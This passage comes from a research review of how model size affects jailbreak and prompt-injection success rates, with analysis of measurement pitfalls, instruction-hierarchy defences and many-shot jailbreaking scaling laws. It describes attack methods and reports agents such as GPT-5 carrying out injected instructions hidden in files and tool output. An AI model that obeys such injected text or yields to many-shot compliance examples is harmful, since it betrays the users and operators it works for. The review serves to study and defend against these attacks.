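Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying chance of success, and give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The two ASRs must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must estimate it accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would break the first condition, however many patients it had. The paper discusses comparisons between systems and attack methods in general, but both conditions also apply to comparisons between model sizes within a family.

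Judges are a common reason for breaking the second condition. Suppose that attacks really succeed at a rate α, that the judge catches a share *t* of the real successes, and that it wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures. On average:

measured ASR = *t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge classifies 80% of replies from each correctly, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (*t*) and 16% of failed ones (*f*) as successes for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. A judge with the same overall accuracy at every model size can therefore still create a size effect.

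If a judge mistakes a small model's confused replies for compliance, larger models look safer by comparison, which can hide the fact that they are easier to jailbreak. This worry motivated the stress test in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*. Judge errors can be very large. Chang and colleagues found that their judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, while a check of its labels suggested 27.8%. Judges can also misclassify replies from more capable models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for a harmful answer.

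### Requests that a model never refused

If a model would have answered a request anyway, its answer under attack is not evidence that the attack works. Models answer some of these requests because their safety training is weak, and others because the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, with which models had complied between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. The set included a request for tips on adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

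Harmless requests in a jailbreak test could make a larger model look easier to jailbreak than a smaller one when it isn't. A larger model that is better at telling harmful requests from those that only sound harmful will answer more of the second kind, and the test will count each answer as a successful attack.

Howe and colleagues avoided this by leaving out requests that a model answers without an attack, but doing so gives each model size a different set of requests. A small model that refuses few requests is tested only on the ones it refuses most firmly, which can make it look more resistant than it is. Using only requests that every size refuses would keep the set the same, though the results would apply only to such requests.

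### Attempts, ceilings and settings

Many studies allow several attempts and count a request as broken if any of them works. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Suppose *p* is 5% for a small model and 1% for a large one. With one attempt, the ASRs are 5% and 1%. With 50 attempts they are 92% and 39%, and with 392 they are about 100% and 98%. The models stay the same, but the gap grows from 4 points to 53 and then shrinks to 2. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, found by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one attack had 392 chances per request and the other had one.

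The number of attempts can change which model looks weaker. If a model always complies with the same 20% of requests and refuses the rest, its ASR is 20% however many attempts the attacker makes. Another model in the family, with a 5% chance of complying on each attempt at any request, looks safer after one attempt and far worse after 50. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) found such a reversal between two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When a second language model kept rewriting the requests, the version with extra safety training was easier to break at low budgets but harder at high budgets.

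Attack success rates near zero can mislead, as can rates near 100%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded 2.05% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.59% against Claude Haiku 4.5, so the model from the larger tier looked worse, by more than sampling error would explain. When the attacker could revise each injection and try up to 64 times, the order reversed, with success rates of 30.7% against Sonnet and 78.8% against Haiku. The two models belong to different generations, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it shows that a ranking based on rates near zero may not hold when the attacker can adapt.

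The attacker's goal also affected success rates. Against Sonnet 5, revised injections succeeded 40.6% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, but 7.9% when the agent had to change something in an application. Against Haiku 4.5, they succeeded 86.0% and 59.5% of the time, respectively. The measured gap between these models would therefore depend on the mix of goals tested.

The effect of decoding settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each word, depends on the number of attempts. In tests on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the ASR for a single reply stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it gave some requests that had never worked a small chance of success on each attempt, and repeated attempts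 make at least one success more likely.

Test settings can also differ between model sizes, as they did in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* That paper recommends using the same decoding rule for every model, keeping the provider fixed and repeating hosted tests at least three times. The models' weights should also be compressed in the same way (*quantisation*). Quantisation had only a slight effect on Wang and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models, but that may not hold for other families or methods.

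### Counting the attacker's costs

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to measure how much computation a successful attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request. They counted the arithmetic operations the attack required and recorded the average number used by the time half the requests had succeeded.

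| Attack | ASR at 0.5B, 3B and 7B | Trillions of operations to reach 50% | Increase from 0.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 99%, 81%, 73% | 20.0, 173.7, 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 99%, 97%, 97% | 15.5, 33.9, 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Templates | 99%, 98%, 94% | 8.2, 13.4, 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

For templates and rewritten requests, the ASRs are so close to their maximum that size seems to hardly matter, but the effort required more than doubles. For optimised strings, the effort rises much more and the ASR falls. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that require a lot of effort and poorly against those that require little.

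However, part of the rise in compute comes directly from the target model's size. The estimated compute for running a model is twice its parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens, so the same query takes about 15 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the smallest. Optimising a string requires running the target more than a hundred times at each step, so target size alone accounts for most of the 20-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from the extra steps the larger model needed. By this measure, compute would rise with size even in a family whose members were all equally easy to jailbreak.

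Whether the mechanical part matters depends on who pays for the computation. An attacker who runs a copy of the model pays for all of it, while one who uses a company's chatbot pays the company's price, or nothing. An attacker may also optimise an attack on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They never reached the 50% mark, but they required no optimisation on the larger model.

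It therefore works best to count both attempts, which measure how much harder a larger model is to jailbreak, and operations, which determine how much computing an attacker has to pay for.

### How much chance in training can explain

Even a perfect test would measure only one trained copy of each size. Chang and colleagues' study of identically trained models shows how much another copy could differ. They call two models *twins* if both start from the same pretraining run, and a *same-recipe pair* if they share only data and safety training.

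Twins are more likely than same-recipe pairs to be jailbroken by the same prompts. A prompt that worked on one model at least 90% of the time also did so on its twin in 75% of cases, and on the other member of a same-recipe pair in 61%.

Repeating a pretraining run does not fully reproduce the model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with the same random seed, starting weights and data order. Small differences in the chips' calculations made the runs diverge from the first step onward. The new models' weaknesses correlated at 0.844 with each other and with the original's, much closer to the 0.811 of same-recipe pairs than to the 0.984 of twins. The correlation fell further, to 0.558, for models that came from a single pretraining run but had safety data from different sources. If a developer's safety data differs between sizes, the sizes may have quite different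 weaknesses for that reason alone.

A test of size usually asks how often a model breaks, and here chance is easier to bound. With the standard error of 3.44 points given earlier for one model, the usual 95% threshold for a gap between two sizes, with one copy of each, is:

1.96 × √2 × 3.44 ≈ 9.5 points

If size made no difference, random variation in training would produce a larger gap than this about one time in twenty. With three pretraining runs at each size, the standard error falls to 1.99 points and the threshold to about 5.5 points.

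Most published comparisons need a threshold at least this high. Chang and colleagues averaged over about 3,200 prompts with 20 replies to each, so their sampling error was negligible. For a comparison with 50 requests per model and an ASR near 50%, the threshold rises to about 22 points once sampling error is included, if the analysis ignores that both models received the same requests. A study of a single attack probably needs a larger gap, because individual attacks vary more between runs than their average does. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order was reversed about a quarter of the time on a second model trained with the same recipe.

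By this standard, the 8-point Llama 3.1 reversal under altered dialogue histories could be chance, though the 16-point gap on a second set of requests is harder to attribute to chance. The threshold also assumes that larger models vary as much between runs as these small ones did.

### A design that would isolate size

An experiment that avoided these problems would need to:

- pretrain at least five sizes on the same data, each about three times larger than the last, with three or more runs per size
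- give every model the same safety training, compression, decoding rule and operator instructions
- use requests that every size refuses when asked plainly, with harmless counterparts of equal difficulty to estimate *d*
- run the same attacks on every size, both fixed and adaptive, and record the result after each attempt as well as the cost
- score refusal, confusion, failed attempts and completed tasks separately, with people checking a sample of replies at every size.

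Three model sizes can show only that a peak exists, while five are enough to show roughly where it is. Ideally, the experiment would include both a set of models trained on the same number of tokens, to isolate the effect of parameter count, and a set in which larger models get more tokens, as developers often do.

Computing time is the main obstacle, since a single pretraining run at 1 billion parameters took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours on a high-end chip. They carried out part of this design at small sizes, using one dataset, three pretraining runs per size and the same safety training throughout. The share of coherent replies to jailbreak prompts that were not refusals fell from 78.4% at 150 million parameters to 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion.

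This score ignores whether a reply was useful to the attacker, so it is closer to *g* than to the ASR, and the first view predicts its fall. If the smaller models vary between training runs as much as the largest, both changes in the score are larger than chance would normally produce. But the larger models also trained for more steps, and the judge's large overcount may have varied with model size.

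## Does better instruction following help injected instructions?

Training a model to follow instructions better could also make it more likely to follow prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text it should only process. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so under this hypothesis they should be easier to hijack unless they have learned whose instructions to follow.

The two earlier formulas for the attack success rate (ASR) combine into one, in which the model has to understand the injected instruction (*u*), comply with it (*c*) and complete the task (*d*):

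ASR = *u* × *c* × *d*

The hypothesis is that better instruction following raises *c*, and not only *u* or *d*. Dividing the ASR by a model's success on ordinary tasks, as in the AgentDojo comparison, removes much of the effect of ability and leaves a rough estimate of *c*.

### An early test: repeating sentences

In one of the eleven winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences. The prompt includes a description of the task, an instruction not to follow any instructions in the sentences, and several worked examples. The last sentence contains a command, and the model should repeat or capitalise that sentence like the others.

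The contest covered models whose training took between about 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). For this task the measure was loss, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that a model gives to the correct continuation:

loss = −ln *p*

A model that gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3.

The smallest models had a high loss because they could not do the basic task. Loss fell until about 10^21 FLOPs and then rose in every series of models, so performance followed an inverted U. Series that began above 10^21 FLOPs only got worse. Researchers later found the opposite pattern, U-shaped scaling, on other prize tasks in larger models.

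McKenzie and colleagues think that models first learn to continue the pattern in the examples and later learn to follow the command in the last sentence. That describes a rise in understanding as much as in obedience. The highest losses are better evidence for obedience, because they came from large models in two series that developers had tuned after pretraining. OpenAI had fine-tuned one series on outputs that people rated highly, and Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to train the other to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Such tuning adds little to what a model can understand, so it more probably raised *c*.

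Using loss as the measure limits what we can conclude from this. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model would still usually give the right continuation. McKenzie and colleagues point out that average loss can also rise because a model becomes more confident in answers that were already wrong. They tested Anthropic's tuned models without the dialogue format used in training, which may have affected the results.

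The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs to pretrain, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If compute alone determined where performance changes direction, every model in a current family would be well past that point.

### Translating questions or answering them

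Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested injections in a more practical task. They asked models from six families, including GPT-3, Llama 2 and instruction-tuned versions of both, to translate 817 questions between English and four other languages. Before each question, they added an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark.

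When the prompt contained no worked example, larger Llama 2 models did worse than smaller ones in every translation direction. Only the translations into English are good evidence, because in the other direction the models mostly repeated the English question, which also ends in a question mark. With one worked example in the prompt, the decline disappeared. Across the three sizes of the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions, performance fell and then recovered in the largest model. Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that a single example can prevent performance from falling as models get larger, and that instruction tuning may do so too.

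Neither remedy worked everywhere. Even with a worked example in the prompt, the GPT-3 models and their tuned versions, called InstructGPT, got sharply worse at the larger sizes when translating English into German or French. Two later OpenAI models of the largest size reversed this decline, possibly because OpenAI built them on a model trained on computer code.

Instruction tuning was associated with the worst results in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a recovery in Llama 2, and continued decline in InstructGPT. One possible reason for the difference is the prompt format. Sun and Miceli-Barone gave the Llama 2 chat models a format that marks the roles in a conversation, which may have helped them distinguish the task from the text, while the prize task put everything into one block.

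Their study also has a baseline problem, because models sometimes answered the questions even without an injection. Averaged over all models, 90% of outputs without an injection ended in a question mark when the source was German and 73% when it was English. With the injection, the figures were 63% and 49%. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more in the language it knows best. But the gap between the two languages was no wider with the injection (14 points) than without it (17 points), so the figures do not show that models obeyed English injections more readily. The English averages also include two model families tested only in that direction.

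### Five sizes of Qwen2.5

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for a single family. It combines 40 injected instructions with six ways of framing them and two kinds of surrounding data, for a total of 480 prompts, and also reports each model's accuracy on clean prompts. The last column below divides the ASR by that accuracy as a rough estimate of *c*.

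| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy without an attack | ASR | ASR ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 75.0% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 91.7% | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| 14 billion (compressed) | 100% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The ASR rises by 15 points from the smallest model to the 7-billion-parameter one and then falls. This trend disappears in the last column, where the smallest and largest models differ by less than half a point. The smallest model's ASR may therefore be low because it often fails at simple tasks of any kind, the same problem that affected AgentDojo.

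Accuracy cannot explain the 10-point rise in ASR between 3 and 7 billion parameters, since both models scored 100%. The rise could be chance, because sampling error alone gives it a standard error of about 3 points and variation between training runs probably adds more. The drop at 14 billion is only 4.5 points, and Yu and colleagues compressed only that model to 4 bits per weight. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which had 100% accuracy and an ASR of 27.1%, 20 points below the Qwen2.5 model of similar size. That gap is wider than any between the Qwen2.5 sizes.

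### GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano

A clearer reversal appears in longer tasks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 computer-terminal tasks, such as fixing faults and deploying software. They hid 56 kinds of injected instruction in places the models might look, including files, file names, settings and program output. GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had succeeded. The table shows three pairs of models from the same generation.

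| Model | Users' tasks completed without an attack | ASR | ASR ÷ tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (smaller) | 65.0% | 8.4% | 13% |
| GPT-5 (larger) | 92.5% | 26.3% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 72.5% | 20.9% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 67.5% | 25.7% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 62.5% | 18.7% | 30% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 72.5% | 13.8% | 19% |

GPT-5's ASR is about three times that of GPT-5-Nano, and ability at ordinary tasks accounts for only part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues also used programs to look for traces of a successful attack, such as stolen files. By that measure, the ASR was 25.8% for GPT-5 and 5.6% for GPT-5-Nano. Dividing each ASR by the share of that model's tasks that passed an automatic test (62.5% and 21.2%) narrows the gap to 41% versus 26%.

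Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as necessary steps in the user's task and carried them out along with it. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack. We would expect both results if better instruction following also makes a model more likely to follow injected instructions.

Persistence could also matter, because a model that stops early may never open the file that contains the injection. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.5). Within a single model, however, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack.

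GPT-5.4, a later model, completed as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5, but its ASR was 12.6% according to the judge. A highly capable model therefore need not have a high ASR. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.4's ASR was 19.6% under the automatic checks, and the judge tended to miss successful attacks that people had spotted. OpenAI has not published the size of any of these models.

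The other two pairs show opposite effects, and both gaps are about 5 points, small enough that chance in training could produce them. In the 2026 competition run by Gray Swan, the largest Claude model was the hardest to hijack. The software around a model also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks on models running in two commercial coding tools, only 22% worked again.

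### Inserted text that gives no instruction

One result that seems to support the hypothesis probably has another cause. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested three published reward models, which score other models' answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score more often as model size increased, although the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most resistant to other attacks.

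The sentences came at random from Wikipedia and other web pages, so most of them contained no instruction. A reward model also only outputs a score, so it can't carry out instructions. Larger models can evidently be more sensitive to stray text for reasons unrelated to following instructions. The effect may be small in absolute terms and easy to train away. In a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained, inserted sentences raised the score 2.33% of the time, and training on examples of these insertions cut this to 0.03%.

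### Ranking instructions by source

The hypothesis excludes models that have learned whose instructions to follow, and developers now train models directly to do this, using an *instruction hierarchy* that ranks the sources of text in a prompt. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The system message, from the company that made the model, ranks highest. The developer message, from whoever built the product, ranks second, followed by the user's message and then any text that a tool returns, such as a web page.

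They define the correct behaviour as a procedure. Start with the set of all possible replies, *B*₀, and take the sources in order from the top. If *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that would satisfy source *i*, then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if any reply belongs to both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer requires answers in English, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to answer in French. Only an English summary meets the first two requirements, so the model ignores the page's instruction.

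This procedure only resolves conflicts between instructions. An instruction on the page to add a link at the end of the summary conflicts with neither of the other two instructions, so under the rule as written, the model should obey it. GPT-5 behaved similarly in the terminal tasks, carrying out both the user's request and the injected one. A higher-ranking source has to close this gap by stating that the model may not take new tasks from tool text.

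Training a model on the hierarchy is difficult partly because a model that fails may have ranked the sources wrongly, or may have ranked them correctly and then failed to follow the top one's instruction. Guo and colleagues therefore use very easy tasks, such as including a particular word in the reply, and check the result with a short program. A second language model writes a lower-ranking message that conflicts with the task, tries it on the model in training and revises it. The model in training earns a reward when its reply still satisfies the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model cannot succeed by refusing everything.

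This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The drawbacks were small. For example, the model's win rate against an older model, o1, in a comparison of chat replies fell from 71% to 66%. Guo and colleagues report these results for only one model size.

Earlier hierarchy training gave weaker protection. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained this way, and found that an existing attack scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, where higher scores mean more successful attacks. GPT-4o-mini also had the second-highest attack success rate in the terminal tasks, at 33.8%.

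A developer can also add an explicit warning against injected instructions to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on five models, using attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and the average ASR fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The largest drop was 69 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest ASR of all 19 models in the main test. Better instruction following can therefore help a defender as well as an attacker, because a model that follows instructions well can also follow the warning.

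### Whether larger models benefit more

If larger models are better at applying rules in general, they should gain more from a hierarchy. The clearest evidence comes from *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which changes how a model chooses its words without changing its weights. The method removes each source's text from the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes. If a lower-ranking source has more influence than a higher-ranking one, the method shifts the prediction towards what it would be without the lower-ranking text. The table gives the percentage of instructions that four Qwen3 models followed correctly on a benchmark of instructions from competing sources.

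| Qwen3 model | Unaided | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 12.6 | 29.8 | 17.2 |
| 8 billion | 12.9 | 31.2 | 18.3 |
| 14 billion | 12.1 | 35.7 | 23.6 |
| 32 billion | 12.7 | 38.5 | 25.8 |

The unaided scores are flat across model sizes, with less than a point between the highest and the lowest, though Liu and colleagues read them as support for a negative trend. With the method, scores rise steadily with size. The larger models were apparently better able to put the right source first, but ordinary use did not bring this out. Even so, the largest model failed more than 60% of the time. Many of the conflicts are also between an operator's rule and a user's request, often about the format of a reply, so they only partly resemble an injection.

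There is less evidence on training. *TRACER* (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to resist injections in different kinds of wrapper. The larger model had the lower ASR before training, at 24.3%. The best training reduced this to 9.4%, lower than any version of the smaller model achieved. This result goes against the hypothesis, since the larger model was harder to hijack from the start. It does not show that the larger model gained more from training, because a model that starts with a lower ASR can also finish lower if it improves by the same amount or less.

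*BASIS* (2026) varied how firmly the prompt template told models to treat the text as data, using six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With the two weakest templates, several of the larger models resisted injections less well than the smaller ones. The study concludes that strong templates matter most for larger models. Of the results by model size, this one fits the hypothesis best, because the larger models did worse when little in the prompt told them which instructions to ignore. But the models come from more than one family, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model resisted unusually well with the same weak templates, so differences in training may explain some of the pattern.

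### Obeying more or understanding more

None of these studies cleanly separates obedience from understanding across several sizes, but two come fairly close.

Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models when the sources of instructions agreed and when they conflicted. When the sources agreed, the 4-billion-parameter model followed 73.1% of instructions and the 8-billion-parameter model followed 85.2%. When they conflicted, the models followed the higher-ranking source 27.2% and 26.8% of the time. The larger model was clearly better at following instructions but no better at favoring the higher-ranking source. Dividing each model's rate under conflict by its rate under agreement gives 37% for the smaller model and 31% for the larger. This is weak evidence that the larger model's extra skill went into following the lower-ranking source, because the comparison covers only two sizes and a model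 that disobeys the higher-ranking source may not have obeyed the lower-ranking one either.

Yu and colleagues examined the models with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On the prompts from their Qwen2.5 scan, a probe could tell instructions from data without error in all five sizes, starting from an early layer. A stricter test on the 7-billion-parameter model prevented the probe from relying on quotation marks and similar clues. Given one instruction and one piece of data, the probe still identified which was which about 92% of the time. Yet the model obeyed 47% of the injections in the scan. Its internal activity contained the information it needed, which suggests that the problem was compliance rather than understanding.

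But a probe can find information that a model does not use. When Yu and colleagues adjusted the model's activity along the direction that separates instructions from data, the ASR on a set of agent tasks barely changed, from 34.6% to 33.8%. Adjusting it along a different direction, derived by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, cut the ASR to 21.2%. So whether the model follows an injection seems to depend at least partly on something other than what the probe detects.

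Two other studies have designs that would suit a proper test. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) trained models first to follow instructions and then to resist injections, so a researcher could measure what each round changes. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 23 pairs of models, of many sizes, before and after instruction tuning. It measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user pushes a false claim, rather than injection resistance. Tuning made the model more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, but its effect changed direction with size, which an average over all sizes would have hidden.

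A test of injections could combine the two designs by taking one model family with the same training data at every size and measuring each model after instruction tuning and again after hierarchy training. Each instruction would appear once as the user's own request and once inside a document. If the hypothesis is right, then after instruction tuning, obedience to the document should rise faster with model size than success on the user's requests, and this difference should disappear after hierarchy training.

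## Does stronger learning from the prompt help attackers?

Larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. This could make them easier to jailbreak than smaller models in the same family. If the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, a model that learns quickly from examples might also stop refusing sooner.

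The main evidence comes from *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which a prompt holds many examples ("shots") of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it mainly on Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2.0. With four examples or fewer, it worked on under 1% of requests in each of four categories of harm. With 205 examples, it worked on 39% to 73% of requests, depending on the category.

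### A law for the number of examples

Success rates reveal little about an attack that almost never works, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gives to a particular harmful reply. On average, the negative logarithm of this probability follows a power law:

−log P(harmful reply) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

- *n* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- *C*, the intercept, sets how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start.
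- α, the exponent, sets how fast each further example makes it more likely.
- *K* is the level that the value approaches however many examples the attacker adds.

A lower value means a more likely reply, and a value of 1 means a probability of about 37%. Values for long replies reach the hundreds because no model is likely to produce one exact text. When *K* is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness.

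Small differences in the exponent α greatly change how many examples an attacker needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that *C* is 10, *K* is 0 and the attacker wants to bring the value down to 1. The attacker then needs 10^(1/α) examples, which is 100 if α is 0.5 and about 316 if α is 0.4.

A larger exponent can also outweigh the better start that a higher intercept gives. In the next invented example, the large model has an intercept of 20 and an exponent of 0.5, while the small model has an intercept of 10 and an exponent of 0.4.

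| Examples | Small model: −log P | Large model: −log P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The small model is easier to jailbreak when the prompt has up to 1,024 examples, and the large one is easier when the prompt has more. Larger models in a family could therefore be harder to jailbreak on every short prompt but easier on very long ones.

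### Five sizes of Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tested the effect of size by fitting the law to models from the Claude 2.0 family, which they label from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. All had gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The attack generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of success on larger models, and on many tasks the exponents were also larger. Anil and colleagues expect the attack to work better on larger models unless developers find a fix that leaves the models' other abilities intact.

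One reason for caution is that the measure reflects both how readily a model complies and how well it predicts text. Larger models are better at predicting almost any text, so they may give a higher probability to the wording of a harmful reply without being more likely to comply. This matters less for one of the test sets, which consisted of yes-or-no questions.

An appendix to the same paper complicates the result further. It covers an older family of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, and proposes a law that includes the parameter count *N*:

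−log P = *C*ₙ × (1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−αₙ) + *C*_N × (1 + *N*/*N*₀)^(−α_N)

Here *n*₀, *N*₀, the two *C*s and the two exponents are constants fitted to the data. The first term depends only on the number of examples and the second only on model size. The exponent for learning from examples, αₙ, is therefore the same for every model, and the gap between two models of different sizes stays constant as the number of examples grows. This law fitted well on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. It failed on questions that test for psychopathic traits.

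So on two of the three tasks, larger models did better from the start but did not learn faster. They can still need fewer examples to reach a given value. Suppose two models share a *C* of 10 and an α of 0.5, but *K* is 1 for the small one and 0.5 for the large one. To reach a value of 1.5, the small model needs 400 examples and the large one 100. Fitting a straight line without *K* would also give the large model a steeper slope. This could explain part of the apparent effect of size on the exponent in the Claude 2.0 models.

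The psychopathy questions are more like a jailbreak than the other two tasks, because they call for behaviour that developers train against. The formula fails on these questions, so the exponent could grow with model size for unwanted behaviour in particular. But this is only one set of questions, and the failure of one formula doesn't show which other formula is right.

### Why safety training moved only the intercept

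Anil and colleagues fitted the law at several points during supervised training on good answers and during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training made harmful replies less likely when the prompt held few examples, which raised *C*. Neither reduced the exponent, and *K* hardly changed. They then trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, and tested them on attacks of up to 30. *C* rose again, and the exponent stayed about the same.

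This is probably because safety training changes what a model does by default, while the exponent reflects a general ability to pick up patterns. The pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 followed the same kind of law on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that attacks and useful work rely on the same mechanism. The training did not penalise that mechanism. After enough supervised training, examples of harmless replies no longer made harmless replies more likely, since the model already gave them by default, but examples of harmful replies still made harmful ones more likely.

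The law also implies that the same rise in the intercept protects models with larger exponents less. Doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). In the first invented case, the model with an exponent of 0.5 would then need 400 examples instead of 100, and the model with an exponent of 0.4 would need about 1,789 instead of 316. If larger models do have larger exponents, the same improvement from safety training protects them less. It may still be enough in practice when a model accepts only short prompts, because the attacker can't fit enough examples in the prompt.

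### Why larger models might learn differently

One possible explanation is that larger models are more likely to let the prompt override what they learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models example texts with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews marked negative. A model that follows these examples should score below 50% when its answers are checked against the correct labels. Small models mostly ignored the reversal. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was wrong. Google's PaLM gives the cleanest comparison, because its three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data and procedure, and there too it was the larger models that followed the reversed labels.

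If this account is right, examples of compliance in many-shot jailbreaking should overturn a larger model's refusals sooner than a smaller one's. But the prediction is weaker for chatbots. In versions of PaLM that Google had tuned to follow instructions, accuracy never fell below chance, even at the largest size. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that this tuning made the models better at learning new labels from examples, but strengthened their reliance on prior knowledge even more. The tuning was for ordinary language tasks, so these results don't show how easily examples can overturn a refusal.

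Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, give a mathematical explanation based on simplified models. Small models have room only for the features of the input that matter most. Larger ones use more features, some of them irrelevant, and so take in more of the noise in the examples. In one of the two cases they analyse, the size of a model is the number of features it can use. If a small model with *r* features already covers everything relevant, a larger one with *r*′ features has an additional error of roughly:

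additional error ≈ (*r*′ − *r*) × (*S* + σ²) / *M*

*S* is the strength of the real signal, σ² is the amount of random error in the labels, and *M* is the number of examples in the prompt. The larger model does worse, and its disadvantage grows as the labels get noisier.

Their tests on Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters agreed with this, since reversed labels affected the larger models more, including the chat versions. An irrelevant sentence also affected the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but had little effect on the 13-billion-parameter one.

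This theory fits many-shot jailbreaking less well than it first appears to. The formula divides by *M*, so the larger model's disadvantage shrinks as examples are added to the prompt. A larger exponent, by contrast, means the effect of size grows with more examples. The examples in a many-shot attack are also consistent, not random noise. Shi and colleagues explain why a larger model might be easier to distract with a few bad examples, which is a different weakness from learning faster from hundreds of consistent ones.

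### The Bayesian account

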